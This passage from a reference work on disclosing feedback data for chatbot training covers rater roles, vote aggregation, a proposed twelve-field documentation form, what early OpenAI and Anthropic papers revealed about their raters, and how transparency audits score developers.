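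The order of the answers also needs a field. In the experiments in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five models judged every item under three rubrics and in both orders, giving thirty judgements per item. A strict rubric made any material error grounds for rejecting a response, while the standard one only required the judge to pick the better or correct response. If response B in the voting-age pair contained one wrong turnout figure, it could lose under the strict rubric and win under the standard one.

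A form should also report how the AI judge's preferences compare with people's. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges' preferences differed substantially from people's and were in some cases biased towards superficial features such as response length. The paper suggests giving judges tools to open the documents a response cites, so the form should list which tools the judge had.

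The screening questions in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) separate models that evaluate other models' outputs from models that annotate other text. A developer should also disclose whether the same judge both labelled the training pairs and scored the finished chatbot, because a chatbot trained on a judge's labels will probably do well when that judge scores it.

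### Extension, evidence or authority

Coyne distinguishes three reasons for consulting raters: extension, evidence and authority. A company's reason affects which raters it should hire, how it should check their work and how it should combine their answers.

Under extension, the company should hire people who tend to agree with it, test them against its own answers and overrule them when they differ. Under evidence, the choice of raters depends on the question. The company needs people who know the subject to learn whether a medical dose is safe, but to learn what a community finds offensive it needs a representative sample or people who are good at judging that community's views. Under authority, the raters resemble a small legislature whose choices bind the company, so it should draw them at random from the public.

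One objection to the authority model is that a company can hardly be bound by people it recruits, pays and instructs. Coyne replies that organisations can delegate power over themselves, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. This seems right in principle, but it depends on the company not interfering with its raters. A form could help by recording how often the company overruled them.

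Coyne argues that extension and authority cannot be combined, because choosing raters for their agreement with the designers removes the independence that would give them authority. Evidence and authority can be combined, as they arguably are in a jury. Real projects often don't fit these categories neatly. InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, but they also asked prospective raters how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups. This suggests that they wanted the raters' own knowledge.

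A form should name the raters' role because a company can otherwise claim one role for them and give them another, which Coyne calls misattribution. Suppose the invented company advertises that "sixty people from two continents" shaped its chatbot's answers on politics. Three staff in California wrote the rule that favours response A, and two policy staff checked labels against it. The raters were extending the company's views, but the advertisement implies that they had authority, and some of the responsibility for the result appears to pass to them. If the form lists their role as "extension", readers can compare that with the advertisement.

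One role may not suit a whole dataset. Coyne would leave tone largely to the designers, factual accuracy to people with relevant knowledge, and political controversies to a representative public. On this view, neither the company's policy team nor its sixty raters should settle the voting-age case. A company could reject that conclusion, perhaps because it thinks it should answer for its own product, but it should still tell readers which role it chose.

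AI feedback needs the same statement. Coyne regards constitutional AI as a mixture in which the designers' principles extend their own views, while the AI judge interprets those principles using what people wrote in its pretraining data. The form should therefore record who chose the principles. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) similarly treats how a company collects feedback and resolves disagreement as organisational decisions that need scrutiny in their own right.

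### Five raters and three training signals

Suppose the invented company sends the voting-age pair to five raters. Three choose A and two choose B. Write d for the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. The company could treat the votes in at least three ways:

- Majority vote records a plain win for A, with loss −log σ(d).
- A soft label records 0.6 for A, with loss −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d).
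- A rule against close calls deletes the pair, which then contributes no loss.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the soft label's loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, so d = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The loss for a plain win has no minimum, since a wider gap always reduces it. The slope of each loss shows how strongly the pair changes the scores during training.

| Rule | Push when the scores are equal | Push when A leads by one point |
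|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.50 towards A | 0.27 towards A |
| Soft label | 0.10 towards A | 0.13 towards B |
| Drop close calls | None | None |

Once A leads by a point, using the majority vote as the label widens the gap and using the soft label narrows it, even though both labels come from the same five people's choices.

In practice, other pairs limit how far the gap can grow, but majority voting still exaggerates it. If 60% of a large pool of raters would choose the even-handed answer on each pair of this kind, a majority of five will choose it on about 68% of the pairs. A reward model fitted to those majority labels would learn a gap of about 0.77, compared with 0.61 for three raters per pair and 0.41 for one. The invented company used one rater for most pairs and three for the rest, so it should report which pairs got three.

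The soft label is imprecise because it comes from only five votes. Five raters from an evenly divided population would split 3–2 in one direction or the other 62.5% of the time. The label also doesn't show who voted which way. If the three votes for A came from Nairobi and the two for B from Ohio, a company that gave each country equal weight would record 0.5. Keeping the individual votes, with rater numbers and countries, would let later users choose their own weighting.

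Real projects also differ on this. *RLBFF* (2025) built a test set for reward models and, to avoid errors, kept only the judgements on which all three annotators agreed. This rule is reasonable for a question such as whether a response contains repetitions, but it would delete the voting-age pair. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about when AI agents should share personal information, collected at least two annotations for each training item and sought more when there was no clear majority. It also reviewed annotators whose work raised many flags, and removed all the annotations of those confirmed as poor.

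The right rule for combining ratings depends partly on the raters' role. Coyne thinks choosing the response with the most votes is usually enough under extension, but inappropriate when the ratings are evidence about a community's opinions. Under authority, majority rule is a familiar way to settle disputes, but it needs a moral defence. A record containing only "A preferred" doesn't show which rule the company used or whether it had a reason for using it.

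### The twelve fields

The list below is this reference's own compilation, and nobody has adopted it as a standard. It combines the proposals above with the three older forms. (Chalkidis's ten questions and the indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index serve a different purpose, which is to score developers from outside.)

| Field | What the developer should record | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
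| 1. Purpose | The behaviour it wanted, and what counts towards the reward | Gebru and colleagues; Gilbert and colleagues |
| 2. Who set it | The people who chose the aim and wrote the guidelines; whether raters serve as extension, evidence or authority | Bender and Friedman; Coyne |
| 3. Prompts | Their authors, topics and languages, and how it selected them | Bender and Friedman; Casper and colleagues |
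| 4. Responses | The models that wrote them, with versions, settings and shares | Adapted from Bender and Friedman's entry for speakers |
| 5. Raters | Number, selection, background, pay and spread of work | Díaz and colleagues; Bender and Friedman |
| 6. Guidelines | The full text, with the date of each version | Díaz and colleagues; McMillan-Major and Bender |
| 7. Judgement format | Choice, ranking, score or critique; whether raters could declare a tie | Casper and colleagues; Lambert and colleagues |
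| 8. Disagreement | Ratings per pair, agreement by topic, and whether individual votes survive | Díaz and colleagues; Lambert and colleagues |
| 9. Filtering and aggregation | Pairs and raters it removed, and how it turned votes into labels | Díaz and colleagues; Gilbert and colleagues; Pushkarna and colleagues |
| 10. AI judge and its principles | Model, version, date, prompt, principles, answer order, tools and comparison with people | Chehbouni and colleagues |
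| 11. Use in training | The loss function, the reward model's starting model, and every chatbot trained with the data | Casper and colleagues; Lambert and colleagues; Mitchell and colleagues |
| 12. Access and upkeep | Who can see the data, under what terms, and what has changed | Gebru and colleagues; Gilbert and colleagues |

The entry in the twelfth field does not have to be public. Casper and colleagues suggest private disclosure to auditors where publication would reveal how to reproduce a dangerous capability. Even then, the existence of the entry can be public.

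Blank entries also need a rule, for the reason McMillan-Major and Bender gave. Pushkarna and colleagues found that teams filling in data cards tended to write "N/A" when they were unsure. A developer should therefore mark an entry that would otherwise be blank as "unknown", "withheld" or "does not apply". In the tenth field, for instance, "does not apply" would tell readers that people made every judgement, but if the field were left blank, a model could have made them all without readers knowing.

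## What did the first published feedback projects disclose?

Between 2020 and 2022, before developers began to disclose less, OpenAI and Anthropic published four papers on training language models with human judgements. All four describe the raters, print at least part of their instructions and give some measure of how often the raters agreed. OpenAI released a model card with its paper on summaries, and Anthropic wrote a datasheet for its collection of attacks on chatbots. The other two papers put similar information in appendices.

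### Summaries of Reddit posts

The earliest of the four, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describes models that OpenAI trained to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. The researchers defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. They were open about using raters this way, which Coyne calls extension.

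They also disclosed that about two thirds of the posts used as prompts concerned relationships or relationship advice, and that they had removed some topics, such as suicide and graphic sex. A long table lists the sources of the responses in each batch of pairs. In 12,779 pairs, for example, raters compared the Reddit user's own summary with one from an early model. The researchers admit that they had no systematic plan for which models to use. Few projects have documented the sources of their responses so closely. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), DeepMind's paper on its chatbot Sparrow, gives other useful details in its appendix, including the settings that controlled the randomness of Sparrow's answers and the format in which it received search results.

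OpenAI found its raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them to complete a training exercise, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the worst performers. The acknowledgements list 36 contractors by name. In an anonymous survey of 21 raters, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino and 62% were women.

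The printed excerpt from the guidelines lists six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, from "essence" to style. Raters had no firm rules for trading one quality off against another. They were supposed to learn this through practice and feedback, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. So even the complete guidelines would leave out part of the standard that raters learned to apply.

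On one sample of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. When researchers discussed a comparison, they agreed in about 95% of cases. Perhaps one of them had often missed a detail in the post, in which case the original disagreement had little to do with taste. They may also have persuaded each other, and the 95% figure is consistent with both explanations.

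OpenAI ran a test of its reward model whose results would suit a model card. Raters made small edits to improve summaries, and the researchers checked whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the reward model 62.6% of the time, so the reward model was more biased towards length than its raters were.

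OpenAI released all 64,832 comparisons. The researchers also warned against treating their labels as the gold standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. For those tasks, they wanted developers to hire raters from the groups the technology would affect. OpenAI's next project involved such a task.

### InstructGPT's forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and used a test to select them. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers on the flags and the rankings, and an average score of six out of seven for the replies.

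The contractors differed from the average user. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Seventeen agreed that OpenAI paid them fairly, but the appendix on raters gives no hourly rate.

OpenAI told the contractors labelling the training data to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final tests, it told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness in most tasks. The printed guidelines are an excerpt from the final-test instructions, so anyone who read only the excerpt would get the priorities behind the training data backwards. The researchers explain in the text that they cared most about truth and harmlessness, but put helpfulness first in training because teaching a model to refuse requests involved difficult design decisions that they left for later.

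A table of dataset sizes is also easy to misread. It lists 6,623 training prompts for the reward model under the source "labeler" and 26,584 under the source "customer". These words describe who wrote the prompts. Contractors ranked the answers to all of them, and had to infer what each customer wanted, usually from the prompt alone. A reader who took "customer" to mean the rater would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's customers had judged four fifths of the data, and that InstructGPT reflected its users' judgments.

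Customers still influenced the result by choosing what to ask about. They were an unusual group because, for most of the project, OpenAI admitted people from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. OpenAI limited each customer to about 200 prompts, removed personal information from the training prompts, and alerted customers that it might train on what they typed.

The table counts prompts, which makes the dataset's size hard to compare with others. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of n answers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. The 33,207 training prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties. That is far more than the 64,832 comparisons in the summary project, but all the pairs from one ranking usually reflect one person's reading of one prompt.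 They are so closely related that the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them together and treated each pair as independent.

Few of the reward model's training prompts were about values. The contractors tagged 7.7% as asking for opinionated content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement.

The paper's best disclosure is its discussion of whom the model was aligned to. The researchers name the contractors, themselves (because they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a chat room) and the customers who supplied the prompts, and add that none of these groups is necessarily the right source of preferences. This discussion fills in much of the second of the twelve fields, "who set it".

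### Anthropic leaves two words open

A month later, Anthropic published a project that took nearly the opposite approach. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" or "harmless". For the most part, they let their raters decide what the words meant. (This work came out eight months before *Constitutional AI*.)

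Raters conversed with a chatbot and chose between two responses at every turn. Those working on helpfulness picked the better response, while those working on harmlessness tried to provoke the chatbot and picked the more harmful response, which then counted as the loser of the pair. This let them keep escalating an attack, but the conversations rarely showed the chatbot handling a harmful request well. Bai and colleagues later regretted the design and advised others to have raters choose the better response instead. The project collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

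The raters came from Upwork and from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where Anthropic restricted the work to people in the United States. Anthropic identified the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and checked how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. It did not select workers for agreement with its researchers. The theory was that people who wrote well would also judge well. That may be true, but choosing raters this way is also a decision about whose taste counts, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it.

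Raters had less freedom than this description suggests. They were given a page of expanded instructions, under which the chatbot should be polite and friendly, should refuse highly inappropriate requests and should never be rewarded for a falsehood. They later received a suggestion on Slack, the workplace chat service, to treat factual errors on important questions as harmful. Anthropic published both, so readers can see that "harmful" was partly defined as the project went on. As with OpenAI's chat room, staff also discussed difficult cases with raters day by day, and a form that covered only the guidelines would omit those conversations.

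The instructions also don't reliably show what raters did. They warned that the chatbot made up websites and told raters to view any link "with great suspicion", but Bai and colleagues report that raters often preferred responses with links that didn't work. Someone who had read only the guidelines would expect the reward model to penalise invented links, but it might well have learned to reward them.

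Anthropic's interface let raters show how strongly they preferred one of two responses, and the instructions told them to choose a button near the middle if the two were equally good or bad. Anthropic then filtered out every comparison with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally.

In one case, the researchers linked the chatbot's behaviour to its raters, which required knowing where the raters lived. When they asked the chatbot whether two men should be allowed to marry, it said that it had no opinion, then described US law and public opinion. They thought it focused on one country probably because workers based in the United States had trained it in English.

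### Guidelines or labels?

OpenAI selected its InstructGPT raters for agreement and explained what it had told them to value. Outsiders can criticise those instructions but can't check whether the raters followed them, because OpenAI released samples of the models' answers to public test questions rather than the raters' choices. Anthropic left much of the judgement to its raters and released their choices, first on helpfulness and later on harmlessness. This lets outsiders count how often raters rewarded a refusal or a dead link, though they have to guess why the raters did so.

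If a developer publishes only its labels or only its guidelines, the labels seem more useful for finding out what a model was trained to do, because they reflect the raters' mistakes and habits as well as the official policy. The guidelines are more useful for holding the developer responsible, because readers who see only the labels could mistake company policy for public taste.

Bai and colleagues argued that companies should share alignment data as a public good and keep it separate from commercial data, so that users' privacy would not be a reason for secrecy. They could see how language models might cause harm, but wrote that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". In Anthropic's next paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, however, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attempts to make a chatbot misbehave and acknowledged that others could use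 them to train a more harmful model. They decided that the benefits of release outweighed this risk.

Anthropic's raters agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor compared with OpenAI's results. On a choice between two responses, coin flips would agree half the time, so it helps to rescale:

agreement beyond chance = (agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)

By this measure, Anthropic's 63% becomes 0.26. The 77% agreement between raters and researchers in the summary project becomes 0.54, and the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors becomes 0.45.

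There is little evidence that OpenAI's screening explains the difference. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them the test, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened contractors did. This group produced no training data, so they may have judged easier comparisons. Anthropic's figure is also uncertain, because it comes from about 320 comparisons, with a margin of error of around five points, and the researchers suspected that the sample was a poor one. They also found that raters who discussed harder subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, so a company that hired and fired raters by agreement could end up with those who asked the easiest questions.

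The red-teaming project reported a lower number, but it measures something different. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read 1,000 of the attacks and rate how successful each was on a scale from 0 to 4. They compared these ratings with the attacker's own using Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32, and rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure. Like the earlier project, this one did not define "harmful", so the low figure is hard to interpret.

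### A survey of workers is not a survey of labels

The red-teaming paper gives the most detail about employment. Of its 324 US raters, 307 came from Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, and 17 came from Upwork and earned $20 an hour. Since people could finish at least two sets of five an hour, Ganguli and colleagues calculated that everyone earned at least California's minimum wage, then $15. They also saw that payment by the task encouraged some workers to reuse a template, repeatedly asking for an insulting word that began with a given letter and referred to a given group.

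Of the 324 workers, 115 completed a demographic survey. Ninety-four were white, 74 had a degree and one identified as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish. The white share is 79% in the text but 81.7% in the table. Bai and colleagues report the same figures for their general pool of workers, so the two papers seem to use the same survey. They also report a second survey of 28 regular workers, who were younger on the whole, and a smaller share of them were white.

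These tables describe the workforce, which can differ a lot from the people who produced most of the data. About 50 people made 80% of the attacks, or roughly 620 each, while the other 274 averaged about 28. If most of those 50 skipped the survey, it reveals little about who wrote most of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues could not check this, because the survey was anonymous and they could not link answers to attacks. For the same reason, they could not test whether workers' backgrounds affected which attacks they tried or how well those attacks worked.

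Linking the survey answers to the attacks would have allowed both checks, but it would also have attached a person's age, ethnicity and sexual orientation to hundreds of offensive messages they were paid to write. As a compromise, Anthropic could have published totals weighted by labels, such as the share of comparisons made by people over 55, but it would still have had to collect the survey in a way that allowed the link.

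### The four projects against the twelve fields

The table below summarises what the papers disclose. The last row gives the form each paper used, which is a poor guide to what it disclosed. For example, InstructGPT uses ordinary prose to explain who influenced the model, and a datasheet has no question about this.

| Field | OpenAI summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic helpful and harmless (2022) | Anthropic red-teaming (2022) |
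|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Summaries that the researchers would judge good | Following users' instructions, with helpfulness first in training | Helpfulness and harmlessness, mostly undefined | Finding and reducing harm, undefined |
| 2. Who set it | Researchers | Researchers, with contractors and customers named as influences | Researchers, who left much to raters | Researchers, who left much to raters |
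| 3. Prompts | Reddit posts, with the share from each forum | Customers' and contractors' prompts, with counts | Raters' own conversations | Raters' own attacks, with topics for a sample |
| 4. Responses | Sources of each batch, with counts | Mostly models trained on example answers | Three classes of model, with counts | Four types of model in three sizes, with counts |
| 5. Raters | Three suppliers; survey of 21 | About 40; screening test; survey of 19 | About 30 regular workers and a larger pool; surveys of 28 and 115 | 324; pay; spread of work; survey of 115 |
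| 6. Guidelines | Excerpts | Excerpts for the final tests; training priority described | Excerpts and a Slack message | Task instructions |
| 7. Judgement format | Nine-point scale | Ranking of four to nine answers, with ties | Choice, with strength of preference | Choice of the more harmful response; rating of success |
| 8. Disagreement | 77% with researchers on a sample; 72% between raters | 72.6% between raters; usually one rater per comparison | About 63% with researchers | Kappa of 0.32 on the success of attacks |
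| 9. Filtering and aggregation | Some topics removed; weakest raters fired | Duplicates and personal information removed | Weakest preferences removed; the rest weighted equally | Possible personal information removed before release |
| 10. AI judge | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 11. Use in training | Loss function and starting model | Loss function and starting model | Starting models and training method | Training of the harmlessness scorer, with details in the helpful and harmless paper |
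| 12. Access and upkeep | 64,832 comparisons released | Samples of model answers released | Helpfulness data released; harmlessness data promised | 38,961 attacks released |
| Form used | Model card, plus appendices | Appendices | Appendix | Datasheet, in an appendix |

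## How do independent audits score developers?

Two outside audits have checked whether developers kept up the standard of those early papers. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, read the public documents of six model families and looked only at how developers chose their models' values and collected feedback data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies out of 100 on topics ranging from water use to whistleblower protection. Five of the 100 points bear directly on feedback data. By either measure, the best-known developers disclosed very little about the feedback data behind their 2025 models.

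### Ten questions about six model families

The survey came out in August 2025 and was revised in September. It covers OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, from InstructGPT in 2022 to GPT-5. Chalkidis first outlined how a company would have to plan, collect and use human preferences, then turned the outline into ten questions, so the standard did not depend on which topics the companies chose to cover.

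| Question | What the survey found |
|---|---|
| 1. What objectives should the model meet? | Some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in all six families |
| 2. Who decided on them? | OpenAI's researchers named themselves in 2022; nothing for Llama, Gemma or Qwen |
| 3. Which objective wins when they conflict? | Short instructions for InstructGPT and Llama 2; nothing for Gemma or Qwen |
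| 4. How did people give their judgements? | By comparing or ranking responses, in all six families |
| 5. How did the company hire, select and train raters? | Details for InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 work, and some for Llama 2; nothing for Gemma or Qwen |
| 6. Where did the prompts come from? | Mostly customers for InstructGPT; raters for Anthropic and Llama 2; vague or missing elsewhere |
| 7. Did the company filter the judgements? | A few rules, such as dropping weak preferences; nothing for Gemini, Gemma or Qwen |
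| 8. How many judgements did it collect? | About 160,000 pairs at Anthropic and 1.4 million for Llama 2; nothing for Gemini or Gemma |
| 9. How did it use them in training? | Through reward models or direct preference optimisation, at least for early versions |
| 10. Did it publish them? | Only Anthropic, in 2022 |

Chalkidis graded each answer from 0, for no information, to 4, for information that meets the standards of open science. Only GPT, Claude and Llama had high-quality information, and only for their early versions. For Gemma, the survey found nothing at all on six of the ten questions. (Google says that Gemma follows Gemini's methods, so Gemini's documents fill part of that gap.)

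The companies disclosed the most about method. They reported that people compared pairs of responses and that a reward model learned from the results, which is true of nearly every chatbot of the period. They disclosed much less about the details that would distinguish one company's choices from another's, such as who the raters were, which prompts they saw and which judgements the company threw out.

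Even a good answer to the first question may reveal little. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty in 2021, partly because the words were "simple and memorable", and Chalkidis found that no developer had seriously revised the list since. These criteria don't determine which response to prefer in the voting-age case, because response A and response B are both helpful, harmless and true. A developer would also need to answer the second question by explaining who chose between them, and there is no statement on this for half the families.

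Alibaba's report on Qwen 2 describes the model's further training as aligning it with "human values". Chalkidis found nothing about who chose the objectives or who the raters were, so readers can't tell whose values Alibaba meant.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 4

Llama is the clearest example of the fall in disclosure. For Llama 2, in July 2023, Meta described how raters wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, rated the strength of their preference on a four-point scale and recorded which responses were safe. Meta also explained that it trained the reward model to score the two responses further apart when the rater's preference was stronger. It left out the number of raters and their backgrounds, but an outsider could reconstruct most of the process.

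A year later, the Llama 3 paper described one new step in which raters could edit the response they had chosen, so some records held three ranked responses. Meta gave no new total for its comparisons and reported that models had generated most of the training data. The model card released with Llama 4 in April 2025 mentions "combining human-generated data from our vendors with synthetic data" and classifiers that help select prompts and responses. Chalkidis found nothing more specific on how raters worked.

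OpenAI's documents followed a similar pattern. Its report on GPT-4 mentions additional comparisons, including synthetic ones meant to reduce made-up facts, but does not describe the raters or the filtering, or give the total number of comparisons. For GPT-5, the survey found a few aims, such as reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but no account of the judgements behind them. Chalkidis says the most recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic do not make clear whether the companies used human judgements at all.

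The decline at Anthropic is harder to measure. Anthropic published no documentation for the first Claude, so Chalkidis used its two 2022 research papers, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* and *Constitutional AI*, instead. Later versions came with model cards and system cards, which mostly report tests. Comparing a research paper with a system card probably overstates how much Anthropic cut back, because Chalkidis found no detailed account of the feedback data for any released Claude.

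### One reader and six families

*Decoding Alignment* is a working paper in which one person wrote the questions, read the documents and graded the answers. It gets some details wrong. Chalkidis finds it unclear how OpenAI collected preferences from its customers for InstructGPT, but the customers only wrote prompts. The survey also contradicts itself on the volume of Qwen's preference data, reporting no information in one place and millions of pairs in another. These errors don't change the overall pattern. Anyone can check, for example, that the Llama 4 model card doesn't describe the raters.

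The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Chalkidis left out the French company Mistral because its documents hardly discuss the subject, which makes the industry look more open than it is. The survey also omits DeepSeek, Kimi and Olmo. Olmo's developer publishes its training data, so leaving it out makes the industry look less open. The results therefore cover only six prominent families and don't show whether a smaller or more open developer does better.

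### Five marks out of a hundred

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more companies and uses a stricter procedure. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots.) Wan and colleagues, from Stanford and three other American universities, scored each company on its flagship model as of May 2025. Each company got one point or none on each of 100 indicators.

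Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes a report on every company it assesses. According to CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta submitted their own reports. The index team wrote the other six, on Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, from public information. The team also ran a search agent built on Anthropic's Claude, but the agent found almost nothing that people had missed for indicators about data and computing.

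Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Since they disagreed on about one yes-or-no decision in ten even with written criteria, another reader would probably change some of Chalkidis's five-level grades. After this scoring, the companies could correct or add to their reports, and the average score rose by almost ten points.

Twelve of the indicators cover how a company acquired its data. These five bear on feedback data:

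- **New human-generated data sources:** the five largest sources of data that people produced specifically for the model, such as a named labelling company.
- **Instructions for data generation:** what the developer told each of those sources to do.
- **Data laborer practices:** workers' pay, the countries where at least a quarter of them are located, and any protections they have.
- **Synthetic data sources:** the main models that generated training data.
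- **Synthetic data purpose:** what the developer wanted that data for.

The indicators also cover other fine-tuning data, such as example answers. The table combines the index's overall results with four of Stanford CRFM's company reports: *IBM Transparency Report*, *Google Transparency Report*, *Anthropic Transparency Report* and *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

| Company | Human data sources | Instructions | Labour practices | Synthetic sources | Synthetic purpose | All 12 data acquisition indicators |
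|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 (100%) |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 (33%) |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (25%) |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (8%) |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |

The 13 companies averaged 31% on data acquisition. AI21 Labs earned eleven of the twelve points, Writer seven and Meta four. Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek earned two each, so each missed at least three of the five indicators above.

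Anthropic earned three points, for listing its methods of acquiring data, identifying its web crawler and telling users how it uses their data. OpenAI earned one, for its crawler. None of these points was for disclosures about feedback data. Anthropic said the missing details were proprietary and Google cited safety and security, while OpenAI's entries for all five indicators read "Not disclosed".

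### Old instructions and unknown wages

The scorers knew that Anthropic had published instructions for raters in 2022, but they gave no point for instructions because it was unclear whether Anthropic used the same ones for the largest sources of human data behind Claude 4. This is strict but seems right, because Anthropic had already changed its wording on harmlessness by the time of *Constitutional AI*, and the original instructions probably no longer applied in 2025.

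The indicator on labour practices is harder to defend. Anthropic publishes wellbeing standards for crowd work vendors, and the scorers acknowledged "significant information" about protections, but they gave the company no point because it didn't disclose pay. Yet a developer that says it is not aware of workers' conditions earns the point, so it scores higher on this indicator than one that publishes its standards but not pay.

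In earlier editions, some indicators depended on information that only a supplier had, so Wan and colleagues now give credit on several of them to developers that disclose what they don't know. Learning that a company knows nothing about its raters is useful to readers, but a point earned for that admission counts the same in the total as one earned for a proper account of pay, location and protections.

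### IBM's perfect score

IBM earned all three points for human data by stating that it "did not acquire net new human-generated data" for its Granite model, so it had no instructions or labour practices to describe. IBM deserves credit for this disclosure, which is equivalent to marking a field "does not apply", but none of the seven companies in the table earned a point by describing its raters.

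The statement also covers less than it seems to, because the index counts human data as new only if a developer acquired it specifically for the model. IBM lists Scale, which supplied some of InstructGPT's raters, among the companies that license data to it. If Scale's data include people's judgements of responses, none of the three indicators covers the people who made them.

IBM generated its synthetic data with two versions of Mistral's Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and two of its own models. It used the data for instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly to make Granite harmless. Mistral had trained the instruction-following version of Mixtral on what it called "a paired feedback dataset", which Chalkidis quotes as a rare statement on the subject. The judgements of people or models had therefore already influenced a model that helped train Granite. Mistral scored zero for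 data acquisition and Microsoft declined to take part in the index, so IBM's perfect score doesn't help a reader find out whose judgements they were.

The entries that earned Google two points for synthetic data have a similar gap. Google disclosed that earlier and current Gemini models generated data, including prompts and responses for training reward models, and that some of its recipes were "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI". It didn't explain there whether people or models then judged the responses. Anthropic, which developed Constitutional AI, got no point for the purpose of its synthetic data because it declined to answer for Claude 4. The scoring is consistent, since companies earn points for what they state about a particular model, but Google's extra points are poor evidence that outsiders know more about the values in Gemini than about those in Claude.

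A developer can also earn a point for a list of data sources that leaves out human judgements. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta gets the point for acquisition methods with a list of public, crawled and licensed data, and information from its own products. But the Llama 4 model card, which the report cites for this entry, mentions human-generated data from vendors and synthetic data in the sentence quoted above. The index's definition of the indicator lists both as separate categories.

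### Did disclosure really fall from 58 to 41?

Wan and colleagues report an average total score of 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in the first edition in October 2023. Taken at face value, these scores show that companies became more transparent for a year and then less so.

Transparency about feedback data improved less in 2024 than the total scores did. In 2023, the index team gathered public information on ten companies and found all of them opaque about data labour. In May 2024, it kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, which helped make human labour one of the three areas with the most new information, even though companies with raters may not have begun to describe them.

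The lower 2025 scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones either. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes the 2025 edition as the first with changed indicators. Fifty-five were new, 36 were altered, split or merged versions of old ones, and only nine stayed the same. The team deliberately made some of them harder. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a very general description of what its model could do, but it now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

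The companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI joined, and all three scored below average. The number of companies that submitted reports fell from 14 to seven, and those that prepared their own reports tended to score much higher. Mistral, which didn't submit one in 2025, lost 37 points. OpenAI and Meta submitted reports and still lost 14 and 29 points respectively, though the questions had changed.

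Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Part of the fall is therefore real, though the averages don't show how much. Chalkidis's survey is better evidence of a decline in disclosure about feedback data because it applies the same ten questions to successive versions of each model family, although it relied on a single grader.

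### Rules for the model, silence about the raters

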